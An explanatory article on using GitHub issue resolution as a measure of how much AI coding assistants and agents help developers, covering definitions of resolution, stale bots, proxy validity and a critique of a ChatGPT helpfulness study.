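# Issue resolution as a measure of how well AI assistants help software developers

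## Issues, assistants and what it means to measure help

Software projects keep a numbered list of issues, each of which reports a bug, requests a change or asks a question. Developers now take many of these issues to AI assistants, meaning any language model system that helps with programming, from a chatbot such as ChatGPT to a tool that edits the code by itself. One way to judge the help is to check what happened to the issue. If the problem is gone, the assistant may deserve some of the credit. Researchers call this outcome "resolution", though they define it in several competing ways.

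Issue resolution is an attractive measure because projects already record what happens to their issues, so a researcher can study thousands of cases without interrupting anybody, and because developers care more about a working program than a well-phrased answer. But issue trackers are designed to organise work on software, not to show how useful a piece of advice was.

### The life of an issue

The following bug is adapted from one in *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents in conversation with simulated developers. An invoicing program stores every time in UTC, the world's reference time. An invoice is due on 3 March in New York, so the program stores midnight there as 05:00 UTC on 3 March. To write the date into a spreadsheet, the program has to subtract five hours to get back to midnight. But two parts of the program each subtract five hours, so the time becomes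 19:00 on 2 March and the exported date is one day early.

A customer notices and opens issue 412. On GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplies much of the data for this kind of research, anyone can open an issue in a public project, and each issue has its own discussion thread. The first record of the problem is therefore text with an author and a date. Others then comment, including a user in Berlin who cannot reproduce the bug because east of Greenwich the second conversion adds an hour to midnight, which leaves the date unchanged. That useful clue stays in the thread, along with the labels that sort the issue and the name of whoever takes it on. According to GitHub's *About issues*, mentioning an issue elsewhere creates a reference between the two places, which lets a researcher follow a problem across several threads.

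Next, a developer writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The developer saves it as a commit in the repository, which holds the project's files and their revision history. A commit records the change along with a unique identifier, an author, a time and usually a short message. Commits are the most exact record in the process, since anyone can compare the files line by line before and after the change.

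A commit on the developer's own branch, a parallel copy of the code, does not yet change the program that customers use. To change that program, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers, the people with authority to let changes in, can review and accept. Opening the pull request often also starts the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the result with what it should be. The result of each automatic check appears beside the pull request. The existing tests evidently missed the date bug, so the developer adds one that checks that an invoice due on 3 March exports as 3 March.

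A maintainer reviews the change. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can leave a general comment, approve the change or request further work, and the conversation appears in the pull request's timeline. If satisfied, the maintainer merges the change, which applies it to the main version of the code. A maintainer can revert a bad merge, which opens a new pull request that undoes the old one.

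An issue often closes without anyone making a separate decision to close it. If the developer wrote "Fixes #412" in the description of the pull request, GitHub closes the issue automatically when the pull request is merged. According to GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue*, the keyword works only when the pull request targets the repository's default branch, and if the developer puts it in a commit message, the issue still closes but GitHub does not list the pull request as linked to it. A researcher who collects only linked pull requests will miss those fixes. Automatic closure also doesn't require anyone to open the spreadsheet and check whether the date is now right.

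This history omits that the developer asked an assistant about the bug before writing the patch. The assistant replied that the program converts the time zone twice, and offered code that deletes the second conversion, in the part that writes the spreadsheet. The developer confirmed the diagnosis but deleted the first conversion instead, in the part that loads the invoices, because this project keeps times in UTC as long as possible. Either change fixes the bug. The merged commit contains none of the assistant's code, and the tracker has no record of the conversation unless the developer mentions it.

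### From chatbots to coding agents

The assistant described so far could be an ordinary chatbot. The developer describes the problem or pastes in some code, reads the reply and decides what to do with it, while the chatbot never works on the project directly. Some developers have posted links to these conversations. In *An Empirical Study on Developers' Shared Conversations with ChatGPT*, Hao, Hasan and colleagues (2025) examined 370 conversations from issues and 210 from pull requests, and sorted the developers' requests into 16 types. Among the most frequent were requests for code, conceptual questions, how-to guides and help with the issue itself. Just over a third of the conversations had more than one exchange.

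A coding agent uses the same kind of language model, but it can also read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Given issue 412, an agent could search the repository for every place that converts a time, delete one of the conversions, run the test suite, correct its own mistakes and open the pull request. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that more than 45% of the agents' actions were terminal commands rather than edits or file reads.

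Developers moved quickly from the first kind of tool towards the second. Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported in *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023) that 83% said they had worked with ChatGPT and 44% with GitHub Copilot, which then mostly completed code as the developer typed. Two years later, it found 31% using agents at work. By April 2026, that figure had risen to 59%, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

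Other surveys reported higher figures. JetBrains Research (2026), part of a company that sells programming tools, reported that 74% of developers had adopted specialised AI tools by January 2026, a category that includes agents and other tools but not plain chatbots. In JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July, 90% used coding agents at least weekly and 68% daily. A few months' growth probably doesn't explain the gap between 59% and 90%. Stack Overflow had only 1,100 respondents, including students, academics and executives, whereas JetBrains counted professional developers and weighted its sample to resemble them worldwide. The exact level is uncertain, but both organisations found that a large share of developers used agents regularly.

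Researchers can check repositories for AI use without relying on what people report. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for traces of agents, such as configuration files and commits that name an agent as co-author. They found them in about 72% of projects created after August 2025, against 26% of older ones. New projects in their sample were disproportionately about AI itself, so the higher figure probably overstates adoption in software at large. Code completion leaves no explicit trace in a repository, as the team noted in the earlier *Agentic Much?* (2026), so the move to agents has made part of the assistance easier to study.

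Some developers still get a diagnosis from an AI agent and write the fix themselves. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote nearly all the committed code in 41% of sessions, but that in another 25% the human wrote every line and used the agent to understand the code, find bugs or manage commits. The most common specific request, at 18% of all prompts, was to understand existing code or behaviour. These were open-source developers who had agreed to public logging of their sessions, so they were early adopters and hardly typical.

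### Choosing a proxy for helpfulness

Nobody can measure exactly how much an assistant helped a developer with an issue, because that would require knowing what the same developer would have done at the same time without it. Help also takes different forms. The developer may have saved an hour, learned something about the program, or avoided a worse fix. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023) distinguish things that researchers can measure directly, such as time with a watch, from qualities such as software maintainability, which require indicators. Helpfulness also requires indicators. An indicator that stands in for the thing one wants to know is called a proxy.

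Most proxies for an assistant's help fall into three families. The first is project outcomes, such as whether the issue closed, whether a maintainer merged the pull request, or whether the assistant's code ended up in it. The second is developer satisfaction, which researchers measure by asking the developer for a rating or infer from what the developer writes. The third is scores on prepared tasks. Researchers typically take an old issue whose fix they already have, give the assistant the repository as it stood before the fix, and run tests on the resulting patch. A fixed set of such tasks is a benchmark, and the usual score is the share of tasks on which the patch passes all the required tests.

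These families do not always rank assistants in the same order, so they are not interchangeable. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected star ratings from people doing their own work with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that can run on different language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding groups of tasks, a narrow majority but far more than one would expect from the benchmarks.

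A model can also score higher on a benchmark without measurably improving project outcomes. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely quoted coding benchmark. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect.

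The benchmark may not be solely to blame. Before Fable 5 came out, the same users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that the authors had merged 95% themselves. Such a merge shows that the author was content with the change, but it may be weak evidence of whether the code was better.

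Such a measurement can fall short on construct, internal or external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. It is doubtful if a researcher treats the closing of issue 412 as proof of good advice, because the developer could have ignored bad advice and closed the issue anyway. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the supposed cause, and not something else, produced the effect. It suffers if the Berlin user's comment had already given the developer the answer. External validity is the degree to which the findings hold for people, projects and tasks outside the study. Even a sound finding from one invoicing program might not hold for an operating system.

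Researchers often state these distinctions without keeping to them. Sjøberg and Bergersen found that 24 of 36 software engineering articles that defined construct validity did not follow their own definition. Construct validity has become a pressing question for language models because benchmarks are now often named after broad abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives "reasoning" as an example, and "helpfulness" is just as abstract.

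### Three verdicts on one piece of help

Suppose three researchers measure how much an assistant helped a developer with issue 412, each using a different kind of proxy. The first compares the merged commit with the assistant's suggestion, finds no lines in common and records that the developer did not use the assistant's work. The second asks the developer for a rating and gets three stars out of five, because the diagnosis was right but the code did not suit the project. The third runs the new test for exported dates on the assistant's own patch and gives the assistant full marks because the patch passes.

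Small choices within a family can reverse these verdicts. If the first researcher had counted closed issues instead of matching lines, the case would have been recorded as a success. If the developer had written the new test to check that invoices are still in UTC after loading, the assistant's patch would have failed it, even though every date in the spreadsheet was correct.

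## What counts as a resolved issue

Before asking whether an assistant helped to resolve issue 412, a researcher has to decide what "resolved" means. At least five states of an issue could qualify:

- Closed: the tracker lists the issue as closed.
- Fixed in code: a version of the code exists in which the problem no longer occurs, even if only on a developer's own branch.
- Merged: a maintainer has let a change meant to solve the problem into the main version.
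- Confirmed: the person who reported the problem agrees that it has gone or no longer matters.
- Still fixed: at a stated later date, the merged change is in place and still works.

An issue can skip some of these states or reach them in a different order. On Monday the developer's branch exports the right invoice date, so the bug is fixed in code while the issue is still open. On Wednesday a maintainer merges the branch and GitHub closes the issue. The customer can't confirm the fix until the next release, and may never return to the thread. In June someone replaces the date library and the error comes back, but issue 412 stays closed until somebody notices.

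GitHub itself distinguishes merging a fix from resolving an issue. In *Users can now choose whether merging linked pull requests automatically closes the issue* (2025), it let projects switch off automatic closing because many teams still have testing or follow-up work to do after a merge. Automatic closing is still the default, so the same fix can leave an issue closed in one project and open in another. Maintainers may also never merge a working fix. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which coding agents attempted fixes, and found that the unmerged ones had often failed tests or solved only part of the problem, but that workflow and timing also played a part.

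Older research already used the word "resolved" broadly. Many earlier studies drew on the bug tracker Bugzilla, which has an official "resolved" status. According to *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017), this status covers fixed bugs but also invalid reports, duplicates, bugs that developers decline to fix and bugs that they cannot reproduce. "Verified" is a separate status for fixed bugs. Studies of GitHub often simply treat every closed issue as resolved. *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* (2023) did this and reported a resolution rate of 83%.

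The definition of "resolved" makes a large difference for issues that involve conversations with AI. In *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, Das, Mondal and Roy (2024) collected 1,012 issues in which somebody had shared a link to a ChatGPT conversation. Of these, 728 (72%) were closed, but only 360 (36%) had associated commits. At least 368 closed issues therefore had no associated commits, either because nobody changed the code or because nobody linked the change to the issue.

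The number of resolved issues also depends on when they are counted. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025) found that half of the closed issues in scientific workflow projects had closed within about 18 days, while the average was 191 days because some took years. A researcher who counts too early will record slow issues as failures. For this reason, *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of projects that maintain scientific data-analysis software, left out issues less than a month old. A month is long enough for a typical issue to close, but not for the slow ones, which are probably harder.

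### Why issues close

According to GitHub's *Closing an issue*, people can close an issue because they have fixed a bug or acted on feedback, or to show that they don't plan to work on it. Closure alone therefore doesn't distinguish a fix from a decision not to act. The person who opened an issue can close it, as can the project's owners and others with the right permissions.

GitHub (2022) added closing reasons to help distinguish completed issues from those closed for other reasons. Whoever closes an issue can mark it as completed, the default, or as not planned. GitHub's developer documentation now also lists "duplicate", which can include a link to the original issue, and "reopened" for an issue that is open again. But choosing a reason is optional, so "completed" may only mean that somebody closed the issue without choosing one. The same documentation describes a feature that lets coding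 agents propose closing an issue, subject to a maintainer's approval, so an agent could propose the outcome that a researcher uses to evaluate it.

Some issues are closed without anyone deciding to close that particular issue. A stale bot marks an issue as inactive after a set period without activity and closes it if nobody responds. *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, by Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, examined the settings of 765 projects that used GitHub's stale bot. By default, the bot waited 60 days before marking an issue and another 7 before closing it, and 688 projects (90%) kept automatic closing on. In one of them, SaltStack, the bot had closed more than 3,500 issues by December 2018. A more recent GitHub tutorial uses periods of 30 and 14 days.

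Projects can exempt some issues, such as bug reports, from the bot. Wessel and colleagues found that 68% of the projects with separate settings for issues exempted bugs. Only 18% did so in the much larger group that applied the same settings to issues and pull requests. The bot can therefore close reports of bugs that nobody has fixed.

Maintainers have practical reasons for closing issues they have not addressed. Bazel (2023), a project that makes a software build tool, announced that it would close issues older than six months that its team had not addressed and was unlikely to address, to keep the backlog manageable. DeVault (2021), in *GitHub stale bot considered harmful*, called the practice a terrible idea and suggested that maintainers might be acting out of shame at their unanswered issues. DeVault worked for a competitor of GitHub and disclosed this in the post.

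The best evidence on the bot's effects comes from pull requests. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 large projects in the years before and after they adopted the bot. The projects closed more pull requests in the first few months but closed and merged fewer afterwards, and their number of active contributors fell considerably. If issues follow a similar pattern, a project that installs a stale bot in the month its developers start using an assistant will show a burst of closures that the assistant did not cause.

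Stale closures are hard to filter out because the bot's traces resemble human decisions. The bot's default label was "wontfix", which maintainers also use to turn down requests, and Wessel and colleagues found that 42% of the projects with common settings had kept it. A later stale program on GitHub recorded its closures as "completed" until its developers changed the default to "not planned", so the same kind of closure can carry opposite reasons depending on the version and settings a project used.

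### When the problem comes back

Developers can reopen an issue that they closed too soon. *Technical Debt Management in OSS Projects* (2022) found that developers in 24 GitHub repositories had reopened 9,677 of 205,927 resolved ordinary issues (4.7%) and 326 of 5,202 issues (6.3%) about technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. *Developer Prioritization in Bug Repositories* (2017) used a set of 1,530 bugs from the Eclipse programming environment, of which developers had reopened a higher share, 246 (16%). But that set is a poor guide to the overall rate, because it was used to test predictions of reopening and covered a tiny part of Eclipse's first 300,000 bugs.

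Reopening is an imperfect sign of a bad fix. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) lists poor fixes and insufficient testing among the causes, but also ambiguous reports and changes in what the bug report covers. *Anvaya* (2015) adds bugs wrongly marked as duplicates and verified bugs for which new information turned up. Bad fixes can also be missed, because a customer whose invoice date goes wrong again may open a new issue instead of reopening issue 412.

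Another approach is to search for later repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged pull requests by coding agents for 30 days each. For 22.9% of them, a later bug fix in the same project changed at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then checked whether the later fixes corrected the original changes, and the share fell to 4.5%, so relying on file overlap alone to link fixes to pull requests would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

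Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents' pull requests with humans' in the same repositories. The odds of a verified follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so waiting a week is enough to find many failures. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the gap may be different for agents in late 2026.

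Results based on reverts are less uniform. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of commits by Anthropic's Claude Code and 1.6% of human commits, but their revert rate for OpenHands was 34% higher than for humans. These results are compatible with the follow-up study, which included only 63 pull requests by Claude Code and counted repairs rather than reverts. A developer who finds a small mistake in a useful change will usually correct the mistake and keep the rest. A definition of "still fixed" therefore needs to specify how long to wait and how to count later repairs.

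### Seven hard cases

The table applies the five definitions to cases in which they are likely to disagree.

| Case | Closed | Fixed in code | Merged | Confirmed by reporter | Still fixed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of another issue | Yes | Same as the original | Same as the original | If the reporter agrees | Same as the original |
| "Won't fix", with no alternative | Yes | No | No | No | No |
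| Workaround | Usually | No | No | If it works for the reporter | No |
| Question answered without code | Usually | No | No | If the answer satisfies the reporter | No |
| Reporter gives up | Often | No | No | No | No |
| Fix later reverted | Yes, unless someone reopens it | Yes | Yes | If the reporter checked before the revert | No |
| Correct explanation that the software works as intended | Yes | No | No | If the reporter accepts it | No |

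A researcher who counts closed issues will probably count all seven as successes, including the one whose reporter gave up. Requiring a code change removes that error but also excludes the workaround, the answered question and the correct explanation, any of which may have been what the reporter needed. Excluding the explanation is the most awkward. Suppose a customer in Tokyo complains that an invoice due in New York shows the New York date, as the software's designers intended. Under a code-based definition, an assistant that explains this gets no credit, while one that changes the intended behavior and persuades a maintainer to merge the patch is counted as successful.

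Issues labeled "wontfix" are similarly mixed. Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025), in *Deciphering WONTFIX*, read a random sample of 400 such issues from GitHub's most popular projects. The largest group, 25%, had little or no discussion. In 14% the reporter had received a satisfactory workaround, and another 8% were duplicates, a category that included problems already fixed in a later version. A researcher who treats every "wontfix" issue as a failure would therefore misjudge at least 14% of them, if Curtis and colleagues were right about which workarounds satisfied people.

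Confirmation from the reporter is the best test in most of these cases, but reporters often don't give it. One substitute is to check whether the reporter closed the issue. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* found that reporters had closed 25% of the closed issues in its sample, and *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* found 30%. These figures don't measure satisfaction, because some reporters close an issue when they give up, and developers open issues as reminders to themselves and close them when the work is done.

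Different kinds of request may be better judged by different outcomes. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* checked whether issues were closed, pull requests were merged and forum discussions had an accepted answer. An issue that only asks a question is more like a forum discussion than a bug report, so a researcher could sort issues by what the reporter wanted before deciding what counts as success.

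### One issue, several conversations

Even with an agreed definition, a researcher has to decide what to count. A developer may consult an assistant three times about one issue, first getting a wrong diagnosis, then the right one and finally a test. One conversation about time zones may also help with several issues. GitHub lets one pull request close several issues, and if ten customers report the same bug, a single fix may resolve ten entries in the tracker.

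In the existing datasets, the numbers of issues, conversations and tasks differ modestly, so the same data could yield a success rate per issue, per conversation or per task. Das and colleagues had 1,152 conversations for their 1,012 issues. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, collected 876 conversations from 823 issues and judged 686 of the conversations to be directly related to the issue. They allowed up to two tasks per conversation, and their task counts add up to 754. GitHub's API also treats every pull request as an issue, so a search that doesn't exclude pull requests can count a problem and its proposed solution as two issues.

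The success rate per issue can differ widely from the success rate per conversation. Suppose a developer resolves one issue after four conversations and fails to resolve another after one. The success rate per issue is 50%, but if each conversation inherits the outcome of its issue, the rate per conversation is 80%. If the unresolved issue had taken four conversations and the resolved one had taken one, the rate per conversation would be 20%. The second pattern seems more likely, since people tend to keep asking when the answers don't work. Conversations about the same issue also share its difficulty and outcome, so treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

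The unit of measurement should depend on the question. A project that wants to know how many of its problems get solved should count issues. Someone comparing the quality of answers needs to judge each conversation separately, rather than give every conversation about an issue that issue's outcome.

### Do developers want the issue resolved?

The case for judging assistants by resolved issues depends on four premises:

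1. Developers who take an issue to an assistant want the issue resolved.
2. Researchers can observe whether that happened.
3. They can credit the resolution to the assistant.
4. The cases they observe represent the cases they care about.

The premises about observation, credit and representativeness need evidence that researchers' records match what happened to the problem, that the developer would have done worse without the assistant, and that people who share their conversations resemble those who don't. Developers' requests also give reasons to doubt the premise about what they want, though it may seem too obvious to need testing.

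Many of the requests involve the kind of work that issue resolution measures. In the data of Ehsani and colleagues, the most common task was writing code (196 cases), and another 120 cases involved finding and fixing bugs. But 18% of the tasks were requests for general information (111) or for an explanation of code (26). One developer asked what Hacker News, a technology forum, was and what sort of people read it. Even an excellent answer to that question might not help resolve an issue.

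Other developers want to explore their options. Das and colleagues sorted a sample of 289 conversations by purpose and found that ideation was the most common. This category includes brainstorming and listing possible approaches, often without any code. Debugging accounted for 18% and understanding code or an issue for 15%. Ehsani and colleagues accepted exploration and planning as signs of a helpful conversation when they labelled the issue threads, so their measure already covers more than whether a fix followed.

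Learning and exploring are often steps towards a resolution, but they may also help developers in ways that issue resolution doesn't measure. What a developer learns about time zones from issue 412 may help with a different issue months later, where no researcher will connect it to the conversation. Somebody who asks for three possible designs may benefit from finding out that none of them is worth building.

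Deciding not to act is a harder case for the premise. Curtis and colleagues found that 11% of the "wontfix" issues they read involved requests that were infeasible, too difficult or likely to add more complexity than they were worth. An assistant that helps a maintainer see this early may save weeks of work. The maintainer would consider the issue resolved but the person who requested the feature would not, so whether it is resolved also depends on whose wishes count.

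If researchers define resolution broadly enough to include a good answer or a sound decision to leave the code alone, most developers who consult an assistant about an issue probably do want it resolved. But a sound decision is much harder to observe than a merged pull request, so this definition makes it harder to defend the premise that resolution can be observed. The narrow definition works reasonably well for bugs that developers have already decided to fix. For questions and proposals, researchers first need to find out what the developer was trying to achieve.

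## Judging a conversation helpful from the issue thread

When a developer posts a link to an AI conversation in an issue, researchers can read the assistant's answer and see what people did with it. Ehsani and colleagues made the most direct attempt to judge an assistant from such threads, and rated 428 of 686 ChatGPT conversations (62%) helpful for resolving the issue. The conversations took place in 2023 and early 2024, so the percentage is weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. The method is still relevant because anyone who judges a newer assistant from issue threads has to decide what counts as a sign of help and what to do when there is none.

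### Links that developers chose to share

In late May 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users share a conversation by link. In *DevGPT*, Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2023) collected these links from GitHub and Hacker News at nine points between July and October. Their October snapshot has 4,733 links, 3,794 of them distinct. More than half were in code files, and 636 were in issues. The dataset stores each conversation with the page that mentions it, but has no label for whether the conversation helped. Xiao and colleagues listed as an open question whether one could reliably predict from the initial conversation that an issue would be resolved.

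In the first attempt, *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution*, Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025) studied 433 conversations with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 from DevGPT. They assumed that a conversation had helped if its issue was closed and had not if it was open, though they acknowledged that other help might have resolved a closed issue. They then checked the developers' prompts for gaps, such as a missing error message or an unnamed programming language. In open issues, 334 of 749 prompts (44.6%) had a gap, compared with 107 of 849 (12.6%) in closed ones. Most of the gaps were missing context.

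To check whether knowing the outcome had influenced their reading, the researchers hid the issue status of 50 conversations and annotated them again. They found additional gaps in only four, so this bias probably doesn't explain the difference. A statistical model based on features of the prompts, such as misspellings and the size of code snippets, predicted whether an issue was closed with 62% accuracy. This is only slightly better than guessing "closed" every time, which would have been right 60.5% of the time because 262 of the 433 conversations came from closed issues.

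For the larger study, Ehsani and colleagues searched all GitHub issues from January 2023 to April 2024 and found 876 conversations, about twice as many as DevGPT had for issues. The issues were split almost evenly between open and closed, so the old rule would have counted roughly half of the conversations as failures. The team discarded 190 conversations as unrelated, including one whose link somebody had posted only to report that it gave an error. The remaining 686 came from 543 projects.

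### The labelling rule, step by step

Two annotators read 100 random threads to find signs of help that they could recognise consistently. The resulting procedure works as follows:

1. Read the comments in the thread. Praise for ChatGPT's answer counts as help, and so does evidence that somebody used the answer to identify a problem, plan further work or brainstorm.
2. Look for appreciative emojis, such as a heart or a like, in response to the link.
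3. Check the commits and pull requests that came after the link. The conversation counts as helpful if they use its code, or a pattern or design idea that it proposed.
4. If ChatGPT suggested code and none of these signs is present, search the project's later commits for similar code.
5. Label the conversation unhelpful if people reacted negatively, or if none of the earlier steps turned up a sign of help.

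A single sign in the issue thread is enough to judge a conversation helpful. For example, one developer's remark, "I should add GPT to my debug toolbox", would be enough even if nobody changed any code.

Ehsani and colleagues ran the search for similar code on 103 conversations. They used NiCad, a program that finds near-copies of code, at its default setting, which tolerates small edits such as renamed variables. NiCad supported the programming language in 87 conversations and found a match in two, with similarities of 88% and 100%. The other 16 involved unsupported languages such as TypeScript and YAML, and the team labelled them unhelpful without a comparison. In total, 101 of the 258 unhelpful labels came from this step, and they reflect a lack of evidence rather than a complaint.

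Applying the rule takes more judgement than it appears from the list. If the developer in issue 412 had posted the conversation about invoice dates, a colleague's reply of "nice catch" would have been enough to label it helpful. Without any reaction, the label would depend on the merged commit, which deleted the first of the two time conversions, although ChatGPT had suggested deleting the second. An annotator would see a match if they took ChatGPT's idea to be "convert only once", but not if they took it to be "remove the conversion from the spreadsheet code".

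A measure of how often two annotators chose the same label would therefore be useful. The usual one is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ehsani and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.89 for the type of task and 0.87 for the faults in unhelpful answers, both of which are high. They gave no figure for the label "helpful", on which all their main results depend. Once the two annotators agreed well enough on task types, they divided the remaining conversations between them, so most conversations were labeled for task type by only one annotator.

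The rule also measures how people in the thread responded to the link, which may differ from how much the assistant helped the person who used it. A developer might learn the cause of a bug from ChatGPT and post the link for the record, and others might have no reason to reply.

### Results by task and by type of issue

Direct implementation was the most common sign of help, with 144 conversations. Brainstorming had 112 and explicit praise had 102. A conversation can be in more than one group.

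The success rate varied with the task. It was 66% for finding and fixing bugs, 63% (123 of 196) for writing code, and 57% for recommending or explaining tools, libraries and APIs, the second most common task with 182 cases. Explaining code had the lowest rate, at 42% (11 of 26). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 61%, so this result is suggestive at best.

System design had the highest rate among the larger groups, at 94% (31 of 33). Ehsani and colleagues noted that most of these developers wanted general strategies or ideas, which ChatGPT could offer without seeing the whole system. The labelling rule probably contributed too, because it counts brainstorming as help. A request for ideas can succeed as soon as somebody takes up an idea for discussion, whereas developers often test a bug fix by running the code.

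According to the paper's summary, ChatGPT was most effective at writing code, recommending tools and fixing bugs. That is true by number of helpful conversations, because these were the most common requests, but not by success rate, which was below the overall average for tool recommendations.

Ehsani and colleagues also sorted the issues into types. An algorithm grouped them by the words in their titles and descriptions, GPT-4o proposed a name for each group based on 20 examples, and the researchers checked the names.

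| Type of issue | Conversations | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility and compilation errors | 86 | 58 (67%) |
| Feature requests for libraries and programming interfaces | 192 | 125 (65%) |
| Installation and configuration | 98 | 63 (64%) |
| Debugging and testing | 223 | 134 (60%) |
| Performance and refactoring | 87 | 48 (55%) |

The authors conclude that ChatGPT did better on narrow technical problems than on problems that required knowledge of the project. That is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence for it. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.39, meaning that differences at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time if ChatGPT were equally helpful with all five types.

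For the unhelpful conversations, the annotators looked for what the developers in the thread had said was wrong. They found 54 incorrect answers, 39 incomplete, 19 irrelevant or outdated, 14 unclear and 11 that ChatGPT had made up. One of the made-up answers suggested a feature that a developer could not find in the library's code or documentation. Incorrect answers were most common in recommendations of tools and libraries, and incomplete ones in requests for general information.

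That leaves 121 of the 258 unhelpful conversations, nearly half. Ehsani and colleagues describe these as unresolved issue threads with no clear sign of a fault. They could include bad answers that everyone ignored, good answers to problems that nobody had time to fix, and answers that helped only the person who asked.

### Which features went with helpful conversations

The study compared 25 features of the developers' prompts between helpful and unhelpful conversations. With that many comparisons, about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Ehsani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. Seventeen features differed significantly before the correction and 11 after it.

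In helpful conversations, developers wrote fewer words and included more but smaller code snippets. They used fewer software terms and mentioned programming interfaces less often. They also used more polite and emotional words and fewer words about causes and thinking. No feature of ChatGPT's answers passed the corrected test. The features covered things like length and tone rather than correctness, so this result doesn't mean the answers were equally good.

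The eleventh feature is the SMOG grade, which was higher in helpful conversations. SMOG estimates the years of education needed to understand a text, so a higher grade means harder text. Ehsani and colleagues explained this correctly in their earlier study, but here they interpreted the higher grade as a sign that the prompts were easier to read. The Flesch score, on which higher means easier, showed no significant difference. The abstract of the journal version, *What characteristics make ChatGPT effective for software issue resolution?* (2025), still describes helpful conversations as "more readable", although the only readability result that survived the correction suggests the opposite.

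According to the same abstract, more popular projects and more experienced developers benefited more. But the number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, did not differ significantly between helpful and unhelpful conversations, and the developer's number of recent contributions was significant only before the correction (p = 0.03, corrected to 0.12). Size was the only project feature that remained significant after the correction, with helpful conversations coming from projects with more files and lines of code.

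Three features of the issues remained. Helpful conversations belonged to issues with fewer developers, shorter resolution times and larger patches. The result for resolution time is hard to interpret because the averages differed by only 0.2%. The test compares ranks, so it can detect a difference that doesn't show in the averages, but the paper doesn't give separate medians that would show its size.

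The difference in patch size partly results from how conversations are labeled. A conversation with a matching code change counts as helpful, and having no linked change is one reason a conversation is labeled unhelpful. Helpful conversations would therefore be expected to have larger patches even if ChatGPT had no effect on patch size. The paper suggests instead that ChatGPT helped developers make broader changes with more confidence, but these data can't establish that.

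The result for the number of developers is more convincing. When more people join a thread, someone is more likely to leave a like or praise, so issues with many developers should be labelled helpful more often. Yet these issues were more common among the unhelpful conversations. Larger groups also tend to include more critics, but the result fits the authors' view that ChatGPT struggled with complicated issues.

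#### Why polite prompts may be a result of success

The largest difference among the 11 prompt features was in polite words. The study counted words over the whole conversation, including prompts that the developer wrote after seeing ChatGPT's answers, so the difference doesn't show that saying "please" gets better answers. The quality of an answer can influence the tone of later prompts. A developer whose problem is solved may write "thanks, that works", and in one unhelpful conversation the developer called ChatGPT a "dimwit" for getting a file name wrong.

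A developer's politeness could also affect the label without affecting the chatbot's answer. A developer who thanks a chatbot may be more likely to thank people in the issue thread and to praise a useful link there. Praise in the thread is one of the signs used to label a conversation helpful.

Similar explanations apply to several of the other features. A conversation that goes badly gets longer as the developer explains the problem again. Ehsani and colleagues observed that developers in unhelpful conversations often mentioned programming interfaces because they were referring back to ChatGPT's incorrect suggestions. They nevertheless advised developers to write specific, concise prompts. The advice may be good, but testing it would require looking only at the first prompt, before any answer could influence it, or sending the same question in several versions.

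The median conversation had only two prompts, which limits such feedback, though two are enough for a developer to ask a question and then thank the assistant.

### How much the success rate depends on the rule

The published data allow a simple check of how the result changes under other rules.

| What counts as helpful | Helpful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct implementation only | 144 | 686 | 21% |
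| The published rule without brainstorming | at least 316 | 686 | at least 46% |
| The published rule | 428 | 686 | 62% |
| The published rule, leaving out the 121 threads with no stated fault | 428 | 565 | 76% |
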